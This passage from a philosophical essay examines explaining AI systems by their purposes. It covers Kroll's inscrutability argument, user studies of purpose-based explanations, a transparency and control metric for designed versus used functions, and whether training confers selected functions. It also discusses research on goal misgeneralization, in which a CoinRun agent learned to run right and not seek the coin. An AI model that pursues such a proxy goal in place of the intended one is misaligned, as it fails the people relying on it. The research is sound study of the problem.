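| High rating but no re-arrest | 200 of the 600 (33%) | 120 of the 680 (18%) |

ProPublica could find the real disparity from the outcomes, as Kroll's third premise predicts, but the outcomes don't settle whether the score was fit for its purpose. Two requirements sound fair: that scores mean the same for everyone, and that harmless people in both groups face the same chance of a high rating. The designers had to choose between them, and the purpose "assess risk" doesn't determine which is right.

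Kroll's argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose chat assistant, because the developer may never have stated its purpose more precisely than "to be helpful". The first premise is true of such an assistant but uninformative. The second is doubtful, since one can't judge whether a system is adequate without specifying what it should be adequate for. Under the third, an investigator has nothing definite to compare the results with. For example, an assistant that comforts a grieving user with something false has done well as a companion but badly as a source of information. The fourth premise doesn't apply at all without a specification.

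Kroll responds that training a system on data without considering what the result should do is "malpractice". That may be a fair criticism of the developer, but it doesn't help anyone understand the system. A better reply starts from the words "or operate" in the first premise. A housing charity that uses the assistant to answer tenants' questions about leases has a definite purpose, even if the developer had none. The charity can collect 500 questions that lawyers have already answered, decide how many errors it will tolerate, and test the assistant on them. Anyone can then examine the charity's reasons for using the assistant.

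With this reply, the argument holds for organisations that define a job for the assistant and test how well it does that job. The argument is weaker for someone who asks the assistant about whatever comes up. The reply supports only Kroll's modest conclusion that no system is *wholly* inscrutable. The charity would know what the assistant is for and how often it succeeds, but not why, so it could not easily tell which change in tenants' questions would make the assistant start to fail.

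Kroll also describes the inability to explain a single advertisement as "merely a design choice". This is true in that a company could have built a simpler system, but that system might bring in less money.

### What people accept and what helps them predict

People readily explain machines by purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them about the behaviour of a blue car. Each person saw seven of 14 scenarios. The researchers told half of the participants that the car drove itself. Participants described what the car did, explained why it took these actions to reach its goal and how the situation had influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently. Even among the 361 plain descriptions of what the car did, 138 (38 per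 cent) mentioned a purpose, such as waiting *to let* pedestrians cross.

A second group of 382 people then rated 986 of the answers, leaving out the plain descriptions. They rated answers about purposes higher in quality than answers about what would have changed the car's behaviour, but answers about influences did just as well. In one scenario, an answer that said the car was obeying the law and protecting pedestrians scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that said waiting pedestrians and a sharp turn had made it slow down scored 4.78. The answers about what would have changed the car's behaviour were at a disadvantage, because the researchers had asked their writers to describe changes, not to explain anything.

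Gyevnar and colleagues put more weight on another result: raters gave an answer higher marks for quality the more they thought it addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted the marks better than any other feature measured. The same people gave both ratings, though, so some may have seen more purpose in answers they already liked. The marks did not depend on whether the writer had believed that a human or a computer was driving. But the questions about quality always called the car self-driving, so this doesn't show that raters judge the two kinds of driver alike.

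People seem to expect something similar from robots. According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), when people explained a robot's behaviour in human-like terms, they mostly cited what it perceived, wanted or thought, and very rarely what it felt.

A preference for explanations by purpose can mislead people. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, found that undergraduates under time pressure accepted more false explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". The five studies in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, with 843 participants in total, found that people accept unwarranted purpose explanations for features of living things more often when a feature's form suits the supposed function. If the same holds for software, people will readily infer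 a motive when a feature would serve one. The suspicion about the airline's missing home page may be an example.

Knowing a system's purpose can probably also help people predict what it will do. If a car is heading for the station and its usual road is closed, it will probably take another. Someone who knows the destination can predict this, while someone who knows only that the car turned left because of a lane marking can't. But Gyevnar and colleagues measured how satisfying people found the explanations, and they leave open whether knowing a self-driving car's purpose helps people predict what it will do. They report that in earlier studies of much simpler systems, such as a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, counterfactual explanations satisfied people more than causal ones and improved their predictions more.

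Researchers can directly measure how much an explanation helps people predict a system's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), judges predict a language model's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's contribution, which can be negative. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend tests of this kind in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, including one that asks people to identify a system's goal.

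Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran that test with 100 people and the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They trained four programs with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly. Participants saw an explanation of a program's decision and picked that program's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

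| What the explanation showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the program in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Its next action, in words | 28.7% |
| The parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

With the second explanation, participants did better than guessing mainly because of the program whose goal was to die. They identified that goal about half the time, because its rewards were negative, but did little better than chance on the other three. Participants were often far too confident. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and when they were given descriptions of the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate.

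People who saw only the next action also preferred sensible goals. They chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although the two were correct equally often. Dennett advised against assuming that creatures normally desire their own destruction. That is sound advice about anything that evolved, but designers can reward a program for any outcome, including losing a life.

### Odd outputs, hidden aims and faults

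A purpose can explain a single output when the output serves it, as when a car stops to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Odd outputs usually don't serve the system's purpose. If a cash machine keeps the card of a customer who typed the right number, the aim of protecting forgetful customers doesn't explain why. A purpose also explains too little when it applies equally to every case. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people refused credit may reasonably expect to hear about the bank's financial goals. But if the bank refuses one woman a loan and grants one to her sister, its goal of making money applies to both. Explaining the difference requires saying what the bank's model did with each woman's figures.

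Explanation by purpose is no better at exposing an aim that the designer does not disclose. If a search engine secretly gives business partners' pages a ranking bonus, "It ranks pages in order to help searchers" still fits nearly every result. An investigator could compare partners' pages with equally good pages from other companies, but only if she already suspected the bonus. Kroll would have her demand the design records, which will help if the people who added the bonus wrote down why. Attributing aims to the system itself can make matters worse. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could describe what its car was trying to do and so draw attention away from the people who designed it.

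Knowing a system's purpose is not enough to locate a fault in it. If a cash machine releases the money before the card, anyone who knows why the card should come first can tell that something is wrong. The sensor may have jammed, or an update may have swapped two lines of the program. The purpose is the same in both cases, so the repairer has to open the machine or read the code to find the cause.

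## A method for comparing designed functions with used functions

Anyone who explains a system by its purpose has to decide whose purpose to name. For example, a company might build a calendar program to arrange meetings and collect data for advertisers, while an office that buys it uses it to arrange meetings and check when staff go home. Fumagalli, Ferrario and Guizzardi (2024), in *A Teleological Approach to Information Systems Design*, propose that designers and users each list the functions they see in a system. The system scores higher the more the lists overlap.

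### What a bee's dance means

The method borrows from teleosemantics, a theory of how one thing can represent another. Fumagalli and colleagues introduce the theory with Karl von Frisch's studies of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in circles if the nectar is near. If it is farther away, she waggles her abdomen and traces a figure eight. The farther the nectar, the fewer figures she traces in a given time, and the axis of the figure gives the direction relative to the sun. Other bees then fly to the nectar.

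Teleosemantics explains what a bee's dance means by what it leads the other bees to do, rather than by what causes it. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) calls the maker of a signal its producer and whoever responds to it the consumer. Suppose a consumer has the function of achieving an end *E*, and responds to a signal *R* with behaviour *B*. Then *R* represents the condition under which *B* would achieve *E*, and the producer's function is to make *R* when that condition holds. For the bees, *R* is the dance, *B* is the flight and *E* is getting nectar, so the dance represents nectar at a certain place.

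This allows a signal to be wrong. If the flowers are empty by the time the bees arrive, the dance still meant that nectar was there. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey's alarm call for eagles. Even if clouds and aeroplanes trigger most calls, the call means "eagle", because the other monkeys look up when they hear it, and looking up helps them only if there is an eagle.

Papineau means biological functions, which come from natural selection. Fumagalli and colleagues keep the producer and the consumer but base functions on what designers intend and what users do, so they don't need a history of selection. Papineau mentions other theories of signalling that don't use biological functions and take the consumer's ends as given. Their method seems closer to those theories than to teleosemantics proper.

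Human signs have no fixed link to what they stand for, unlike a bee's dance, which means the same thing to every bee in the hive. A star on a screen may mark a favourite in one program and a rating in another, and a third program may mark favourites with a heart. Fumagalli and colleagues think that software has the same problem because designers can't meet all their users, they can't know all their users' goals, and users see functions in a system that nobody put there.

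### Two lists of functions

The method has four steps, which designers and users can repeat as often as they like:

1. *Producing*: the designer makes a system with certain functions.
2. *Consuming*: the user uses some of its functions for ends of their own.
3. *Assessing*: both judge whether this worked.
4. *Revising*: the designer changes the system, and the user decides whether to go on using it.

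Fumagalli and colleagues describe this as a negotiation over what counts as success, and they take continued use as evidence that the two sides have agreed. That evidence is weak when users have little choice, such as when an employer makes everyone use the same calendar.

By a function they mean a feature that lets somebody achieve a purpose. The designer lists the functions she expressly designed, and the user lists the ones he uses. A function can then be:

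- *Successful*: the designer designed it and the user uses it.
- *Unused*: the designer designed it, but the user doesn't use it. Often the user doesn't know about it, as with a translation service hidden away in a search engine. Some unused functions are unwelcome, such as a social network's profiling of its members.
- *Undesigned*: the user uses it, but the designer didn't design it. People draw logos with a tool meant for diagrams, and spread false news on social networks.

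A designer who learns of an undesigned function can make it easier to use, which Fumagalli and colleagues call relaxing, or try to prevent it, which they call constraining.

### Transparency and control

Let *P* be the set of designed functions and *C* the set of used ones. The number of successful functions is |*P* ∩ *C*|, the size of the overlap. The scores are

transparency = |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*P*|

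control = |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

Fumagalli and colleagues adapted transparency from recall and control from precision, two measures of search quality. Suppose a library has four books on a topic, and a search returns six books, three of them on the topic. The search's recall is three quarters because it found three of the four relevant books. Its precision is half because three of the six books it returned are relevant.

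They work through a case with the same numbers, which also fit the calendar. Suppose the company designed four functions: arranging meetings, sending reminders, showing when colleagues are free, and collecting data for advertisers. The office uses six. It arranges meetings, sends reminders and looks up when colleagues are free, but it also keeps a diary, logs working hours and monitors when staff go home. Transparency is 3/4 = 0.75 and control is 3/6 = 0.5. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

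2 × (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two scores. A system with a transparency of 1 and a control of 0.1 would score 0.18 overall, whereas its ordinary average would be 0.55. Fumagalli and colleagues count ten functions in their case, but this includes the shared ones twice, so there are seven different functions.

They also sketch a ranked version for future work, in which designers list functions in order of importance. Suppose a designer lists six functions, and users use the ones ranked 1, 4 and 5. Plain transparency is 3/6 = 0.5. The ranked score starts with a share for each function in use, which is the fraction of functions from the top of the list down to that one that are in use. These shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, and the ranked score is their average, 0.7. If users used only the functions ranked 4, 5 and 6, the ranked score would be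 0.38.

The ranked score can fall when people use more of the designed functions, which is a flaw. If they used only the top function, the average would be 1/1 = 1, a perfect score. If they started using two more, it would drop to 0.7, because the formula divides by the number of functions in use. For the ranked version of control, Fumagalli and colleagues divide by the length of the whole list. Doing the same here would give 0.17 for the top function alone and 0.35 for all three, which at least puts the two cases in the right order.

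### Schema.org and ChatGPT

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the method with two real systems, but they don't draw up full lists of functions or calculate any scores.

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for labelling the data on web pages so that a search engine can detect, for example, that a page contains a recipe. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex founded it, and it came out in 2011. Its stated mission is to create, maintain and promote such vocabularies. People use it to mark up job advertisements and hotel pages, as intended, but researchers have also used it to build tourism assistants and to train machine-learning models that match products. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that its designers have little control.

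It isn't clear that this is a failure. In one footnote, they say that a function is successful only if it is both designed and used, even though some undesigned functions are useful. In another, they say that undesigned functions are unsuccessful when they conflict with a stated goal, "not merely because they were undesigned". The formulas follow the stricter rule. Under the milder rule, the office's diary and its log of working hours would not count against the calendar if they conflict with nobody's goals, and leaving them out of the count would raise its control from 0.5 to 0.75.

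The stricter rule is open to an old criticism. Introna (1996), in *Notes on ateleological information systems development*, argued that developing systems around fixed purposes leads to "dead" systems that make very little sense to their users. Fumagalli and colleagues expect users to find new functions and see the mismatch between the lists as a source of innovation, but each new function a user finds lowers the control score.

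ChatGPT is harder to assess because so many people contributed to it. Fumagalli and colleagues count as designers both OpenAI and the people who wrote its training text, such as Wikipedia's contributors. They suggest that if those contributors' purpose is what matters, ChatGPT is for answering encyclopaedic questions and not specialised medical ones. This use of "designer" is too broad, because Wikipedia's contributors never decided what ChatGPT should do, just as steelmakers don't decide what corkscrews are for.

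OpenAI's stated purpose, to develop AI that benefits humanity as a whole, is too vague to compare with a list of uses. A generous assessor could count almost any harmless use as designed, and a strict one could count none. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, examine a related excuse, that companies aren't to blame for the harm their AI systems do because the technology is general-purpose. They find it puzzling that a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones, though they think the excuse is persuasive in some circumstances. A company that gives only a vague purpose may be preparing this excuse, or it may not know what people will do with its product.

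Some of Fumagalli and colleagues' remarks about ChatGPT's abilities are out of date. They report that it fails at simple mathematical problems and quote a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of events after 2021. ChatGPT can now search the web, and an OpenAI model has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson reported in October 2026. Their point about teaching still holds, because a student who gets a correct answer from a chatbot hasn't necessarily learnt any mathematics.

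They also treat ChatGPT's wrong and harmful answers as signs of undesigned functions. But by their definition, an undesigned function is one that somebody uses. A propagandist might use false answers, but a student who gets a wrong one isn't using the mistake for anything. The student's wrong answer is a failure, and neither score measures failure. If the calendar sent half its reminders a day late, sending reminders would still be a successful function, because the company designed it and the office uses it. Users and designers are supposed to notice such problems when they assess the system, but the formulas don't include their judgments.

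### Changing the scores

The calendar's scores can rise without the calendar improving. The table shows how various changes, each made separately to the original lists, affect the scores.

| Change | Transparency | Control | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Both lists split "arranging meetings" into proposing a time, inviting people and booking a room | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
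| Only the company's list splits it | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The company leaves data collection off its list | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The company stops the office from monitoring staff | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The company makes monitoring staff an official feature | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Splitting one shared function into three raises all the scores, although the program and the way people use it stay the same. If only the company splits it, the scores fall sharply, because "arranging meetings" no longer matches anything on the company's list.

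Because people can describe the same function in different ways, Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that designers and users should pick functions from a shared list, to which they can add, and that software could match descriptions with similar meanings. This would resolve the mismatch in the table's third row. But somebody still has to decide how finely the list divides functions, and two systems are comparable only if their lists divide them equally finely.

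There may be no natural place to stop dividing functions. *Technological Understanding* (2025) distinguishes an artefact's direct aim, such as producing a medical image of a certain resolution, from its ultimate aim, such as better diagnosis. A hospital could reasonably list either or both as functions. Teleosemantics has a similar problem with frogs, which snap at passing insects. The brain state that triggers the snap helps the frog catch the insect, fill its stomach and get nutrients into its blood, so it is unclear which of these the state is about.

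Papineau answers that each component has a specific function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so if the blood carries no oxygen, the fault may lie with the lungs. By this rule, booking a room would be a separate function if the calendar had a separate component for it. The number of functions would then depend on how the programmers had divided their code, which users can't see. But nobody could change that number just by rewording a list.

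### Undeclared, harmful and rarely used functions

A company that hides its data collection gets a perfect transparency score, which matters for cases like the secret bonus in a search engine's ranking. Fumagalli and colleagues say that designers and users must declare even questionable functions, and that leaving one out is irresponsible. They admit that recommending this won't be enough, and suggest a public register of AI systems with an international authority to check the entries. They compare this to the rules that made food companies print ingredients on their labels. But a laboratory can find an undeclared additive by analysing the food, whereas an inspector who reads a ranking formula can find a bonus without learning why it is there. The EU's AI Act also relies on what providers declare when it defines a system's intended purpose.

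Another problem, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that the company gets a higher score for turning staff monitoring into an official feature than for stopping it. Each function counts once, whether it is harmful, trivial or the main reason people bought the program. Fumagalli and colleagues accept that some functions matter more than others, and expect the formulas to need weights or rankings. Weights alone wouldn't solve this, because a harmful function shouldn't add to the score at all. Someone would also have to decide which functions are harmful, and the manager who monitors departure times may not agree with the staff.

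The manager and the staff are both users, and the method combines their lists into one. With many users, the control score can become very low, because one person's odd use counts as much as something thousands of people do every day. Fumagalli and colleagues mention that one could also score each user separately. An employee who only arranges meetings, sends reminders and looks up free times would then have a control score of 1, even though her manager uses the same program to watch her. Fumagalli and colleagues concede that combining lists can't determine what counts as success for a group, and they leave this for later work.

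Fumagalli and colleagues describe transparency as a measure of how aware users are of what they can do with a system. But the measure counts the functions they use, and people can know about a function without using it. If the company announced its data collection on the opening screen, the score would still be 0.75. Some functions are also meant for rare occasions. A fire escape would lower the transparency of a building that has never had a fire. To measure awareness, one would need a third list, of the functions users know about, and would divide the size of its overlap with *P* by |*P*|.

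Fumagalli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their way of evaluating systems "still needs to be practically tested". They have also put off developing a full methodology, and they say they haven't dealt with unforeseen risks that emerge only when a system is running. For now, the lists are more useful than the scores, because a score of 0.6 doesn't reveal the company's data collection or the office's monitoring. If the office compared its own list with an honest one from the company, it would discover the data collection, and the company would discover the monitoring.

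### Two related approaches

Goal-oriented requirements engineering also starts from purposes. Before analysts specify what software must do, they identify the people it will affect, find out their goals and break these down into smaller ones. One language for this, *i\**, represents people and organisations that depend on one another for goals, tasks and resources. Fumagalli and colleagues think their approach could be expressed in such a language, but they object that analysts usually overlook the goals of the designer or the organisation behind the system. An analyst working for the calendar company might record that offices want to arrange meetings but omit that the company wants to sell data.

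In other respects, this older approach has features that the scores need. Analysts arrange goals in levels, so they can record booking a room as part of arranging a meeting rather than as a separate success. They also write non-functional requirements, which specify how well a system must work, such as how promptly it must send a reminder.

Semiotic engineering, which Clarisse de Souza set out in a 2005 book, treats software as a means of communication between designers and users. The designers of an online shop, for example, use a search bar, a basket and a checkout to show shoppers what they can do and in what order. Designers therefore have to work out what they want to communicate before they design anything. This approach is concerned with whether users understand the designers, and that understanding is closer to awareness than a count of the functions users use. *Philosophical reflections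 on conceptual modeling as communication* (2025) similarly argues that designers are communicating when they model the things a system deals with, and that the model needs revising for as long as people use it.

*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) turns a related idea into a mathematical game. The designer knows a fact about the environment that the user doesn't, and arranges an artefact so that the user can infer that fact and reach a goal. The game assumes that the designer knows the user's goal and that both want to achieve it. Fumagalli and colleagues deny that designers can know all their users' goals, and a company that secretly collects data isn't only trying to help its users.

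Two of the three authors, Fumagalli and Ferrario, have since returned to systems like ChatGPT in *Leveraging teleological explanation to support general-purpose AI assessment* (2025). They observe that "general purpose" sometimes means that a system's purposes are unclear. They propose using explanation by purpose to clarify what such systems are for, compare them, and help design benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks could measure how well a system does a job, which transparency and control leave out. But someone still has to choose the job, and for a general-purpose model that will often be the user.

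## Whether training gives a network functions its designers did not intend

Every function of the calendar program is on the company's list or the office's, because somebody designed the program to perform it or uses the program for it. A trained neural network may also have functions that nobody would think to list. Training keeps changes to the network's weights that raise its score, much as natural selection kept traits that helped animals reproduce. Hearts acquired the function of pumping blood without anyone intending it, so perhaps parts of a network acquire functions in the same way.

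### Training as a kind of selection

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. If a process of selection keeps a thing because of some effect it had, that effect is the thing's selected function.
2. Training is a process of selection, because it strengthens patterns of weights that improve the score and weakens others.
3. Some patterns in the finished network improved the score by having a particular effect.

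It follows that these patterns have selected functions, even if no designer ever thought of them.

Someone who thinks an artefact's functions come from intentions will reject the first premise. The third premise needs separate evidence for each pattern, since a pattern may be left over from the random starting weights or be a side effect of a useful pattern.

The usual objection to the second premise is that natural selection works on many organisms that vary and reproduce, whereas training adjusts a single network, which has no offspring. But some philosophers don't require offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Justin Garson counts it as selection if some things last longer than others because of what they do, even if none of them makes copies. Connections between brain cells would then qualify, since some survive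 while others disappear. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that a single network contains competing variants, because its random starting weights contain many patterns and gradient descent (the repeated small steps that reduce the error) amplifies the ones that help.

A definition this loose might include too much. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach because they are hard, but their hardness has no function. Garson excludes pebbles because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Patterns in a network do affect one another's chances, because once one pattern has removed most of the error, little remains to strengthen competing patterns.

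Another reply starts from a method that looks more like evolution, which changes one network's weights at random and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that depends on the score. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that this amounts to gradient descent with some noise, and that it needs only one copy of the network. This gives the reply limited support, because ordinary gradient descent calculates an improvement before making it and so has no failed variants to reject. Selected functions depend on history, and two processes can produce similar networks through different histories.

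*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) accepts that the changes in training aren't random and compares training to selective breeding, in which breeders also control how offspring vary. The comparison shows that selection can be guided, but a breeder still chooses among several animals. The second premise therefore depends on something like Garson's definition. People who think selection requires variants that reproduce can reject that definition, but they must then also deny that the brain connections an animal keeps through learning have selected functions.

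Bamford objects that airbag triggers already had a purpose before anyone tested them. This objection is weaker for trained networks, because nobody intended any pattern of weights for any purpose before training began.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

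The agent picked up many coins because they were often in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment of the same kind, in which the trained agent got 59 per cent of the coins. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

If the designers' intention determines what the agent's running was for, it was for getting the coin. Millikan would agree that the agent has this as a derived function, since people who wanted coins made the agent.

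The agent's history of rewards doesn't settle the matter so easily, because in training "reach the coin" and "go right" always earned the same points. A toy model with two weights shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent goes right when *s* = *au* + *bv* is positive and left when it is negative. Let *u* be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let *v* be 1 as long as there is more of the level to the right. In training, both are always 1. If training pushes *s* towards 1, the error is *L* = ½(1 − *a* − *b*)², and

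∂*L*/∂*a* = ∂*L*/∂*b* = −(1 − *a* − *b*)

so every step changes both weights by the same amount.

| Starting weights | Trained weights | *s* in training | *s* when the coin is behind the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.6 | 1 | 0.2, so it keeps going right |
| *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 | 1 | −0.2, so it turns back |

Both agents do equally well in training, and only their random starting weights explain why one later turns back. In a real network, one of the two habits may also be easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues think "go right" was easier.

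On the causal-role account, the answer depends on which capacity one is explaining. Running right contributes to the agent's capacity to collect coins in the training levels and to its capacity to reach the far end of any level, so it has a function relative to each.

"Go right" is only one description of what the agent learned, and it may instead have learned to head for the end wall. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which guided the actor's training by estimating how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and did not depend significantly on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Training with a single reward had given the actor and critic different tendencies,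 neither of which was to seek coins.

### Flies or small dark things

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres from a frog's eye respond to small dark objects moving across its view. A frog will snap at a pellet as well as a fly. Responding to a pellet is a mistake if the detector is for finding flies, but not if it is for finding small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were edible insects, so a frog would have eaten equally well with either kind of detector. Jerry Fodor concluded that natural selection can't determine which of the two functions the detector has.

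Selection theorists have given different answers. Millikan says food, because that is what the rest of the frog needs from the detector, and a frog gains nothing from a pellet. Neander says small, dark, moving things, because the detector can respond to those. Applied to CoinRun, Millikan's approach favours the coin, since running right would have earned nothing in a level without one. Neander's favours going right, or whatever feature of the screen the actor responded to. Papineau's rule that a component's function is its most immediate effect also favours going right. People can therefore agree on everything that happened in training and still disagree about what it selected for.

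Unlike the evolution of frogs, training can be run again with a different history. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. The toy model shows why a few such levels can matter. If the agent must also go left when the coin is behind it, the weights have to satisfy *a* + *b* = 1 and −*a* + *b* = −1. The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the agent follows the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then sought coins anywhere.

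*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term *distinguishing* for levels like these, where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a substitute for it lead to different results. If training includes no distinguishing levels, the rewards give no reason to say that training selected for one goal rather than the other. But including some doesn't guarantee the intended result. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, varying the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

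Designers also have to think of the right distinction, such as the one between an object's colour and its shape. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a diagonal line that appeared in different positions but was always yellow. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

One can also infer a goal from behaviour, without relying on history. Langosco and colleagues use Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change a probability. If *τ* is what the agent did and *R* is a possible goal, then

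*P*(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *P*(*τ* | *R*) *P*(*R*)

Suppose an agent's goal is initially equally likely to be "reach the coin" or "go right". Watching it in the training levels leaves the probabilities equal, since both goals would produce the same behaviour there. Now suppose the agent runs past a coin, which it had a 1 per cent chance of doing under the first goal and a 50 per cent chance under the second. The probability that its goal is "go right" rises to 50/51, or about 98 per cent.

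*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a different test of intention, which is whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were already guaranteed. The agent from the ordinary training would still run to the end of the level if it were certain to get the coin, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin. By the same test, an agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get the coin. Both methods help predict what an agent will do, but neither explains how it came to behave that way.

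### What a language model's states are about

The same problem affects the internal states of language models, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Suppose one pattern in those numbers appears whenever the text is about rain. On most teleosemantic theories, the pattern represents rain only if it has the function of carrying information about rain. What training selected for would then help determine what the model's states represent, if they represent anything.

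*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), and that any implicit beliefs the models may have concern which tokens go together. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from the training objective that predicting tokens is all a model does. The objective does not completely describe the system that training produces. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but it has produced organs with more specific functions, such as eyes for seeing.

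Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of a model's states can be about the world. To be about something, a state must carry information about it, and training must have selected the state for carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet because people who live in the world wrote the training text. The model's links to the world are indirect, but most people have also learned about uranium only from others.

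Their main argument for the second condition concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. People rank the model's answers by standards that include factual accuracy, and training makes highly ranked answers more likely. Suppose they rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. States that carry the right information lead to the preferred answer, so training strengthens them. If the model later answers "Sydney", something in it has failed to perform its function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that fine-tuning eliminates inappropriate answers *because* they are inappropriate, while pre-training, the earlier training on raw text, only favours probable continuations.

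Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. They argue that a model can track a state of affairs more efficiently than it can memorise the countless ways of describing it. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found internal states in the model that matched the contents of each square. When they altered one of these states, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

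The frog puzzle arises here too, because the position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a summary of the list. If someone recorded a move wrongly, the model's state would match the record rather than the physical board. But a person who followed the game in a newspaper that printed this record would make the same mistake, and her thoughts would still be about the board.

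*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reaches a different conclusion from the same kind of theory. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cases where belief and fact differ support the second claim. If most of the people ranking answers believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, training will reward the model for saying so, even though it is false.

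That is a good objection to the argument from fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply to every kind of training. If a computer tests a model's programs during training by running them, a program that crashes gets no reward, whatever anyone believes about it. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about robots, whose training can depend on whether their actions succeed. A model trained in several ways may have some states that track beliefs and others that track facts.

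Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about exactly what a state represents, because they see theories of representation as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. CoinRun is a reason to take those worries more seriously, because the goals "reach the coin" and "go right" were equivalent in training but led to very different behaviour afterwards. Likewise, when people are wrong, a model that tracks what they believe will behave differently from one that tracks the truth.

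In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, which appeared in a journal issue dated 2023 but published in 2026, Cojocariu grants that training involves real selection but asks, "selection against what?" A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model faces only the judgement of people reading its text, so he thinks its connection to the world comes from them. He imagines settlers on Mars using a model trained on Earth. They soon use "outside" differently because going outside can kill them, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

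The Mars example shows only that the model's information is out of date, and its states could still be about the world. A frog in a pond full of pellets would also make mistakes, and selection theorists treat those mistakes as evidence that its states represent something. Nor does representation seem to be ruled out because people set the standards the model was trained to meet. Breeders decided which dogs were good at pointing out game birds, and the dogs' pointing is still about birds. However, Cojocariu's objection is stronger when it comes to what the model can respond to, since a dog can smell the bird but a text-only model has only text.

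### Functions without a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, on their view, a network's states would have no functions and represent nothing if its random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. Yet the two networks would respond identically to every input, so no experiment on them could reveal the difference.

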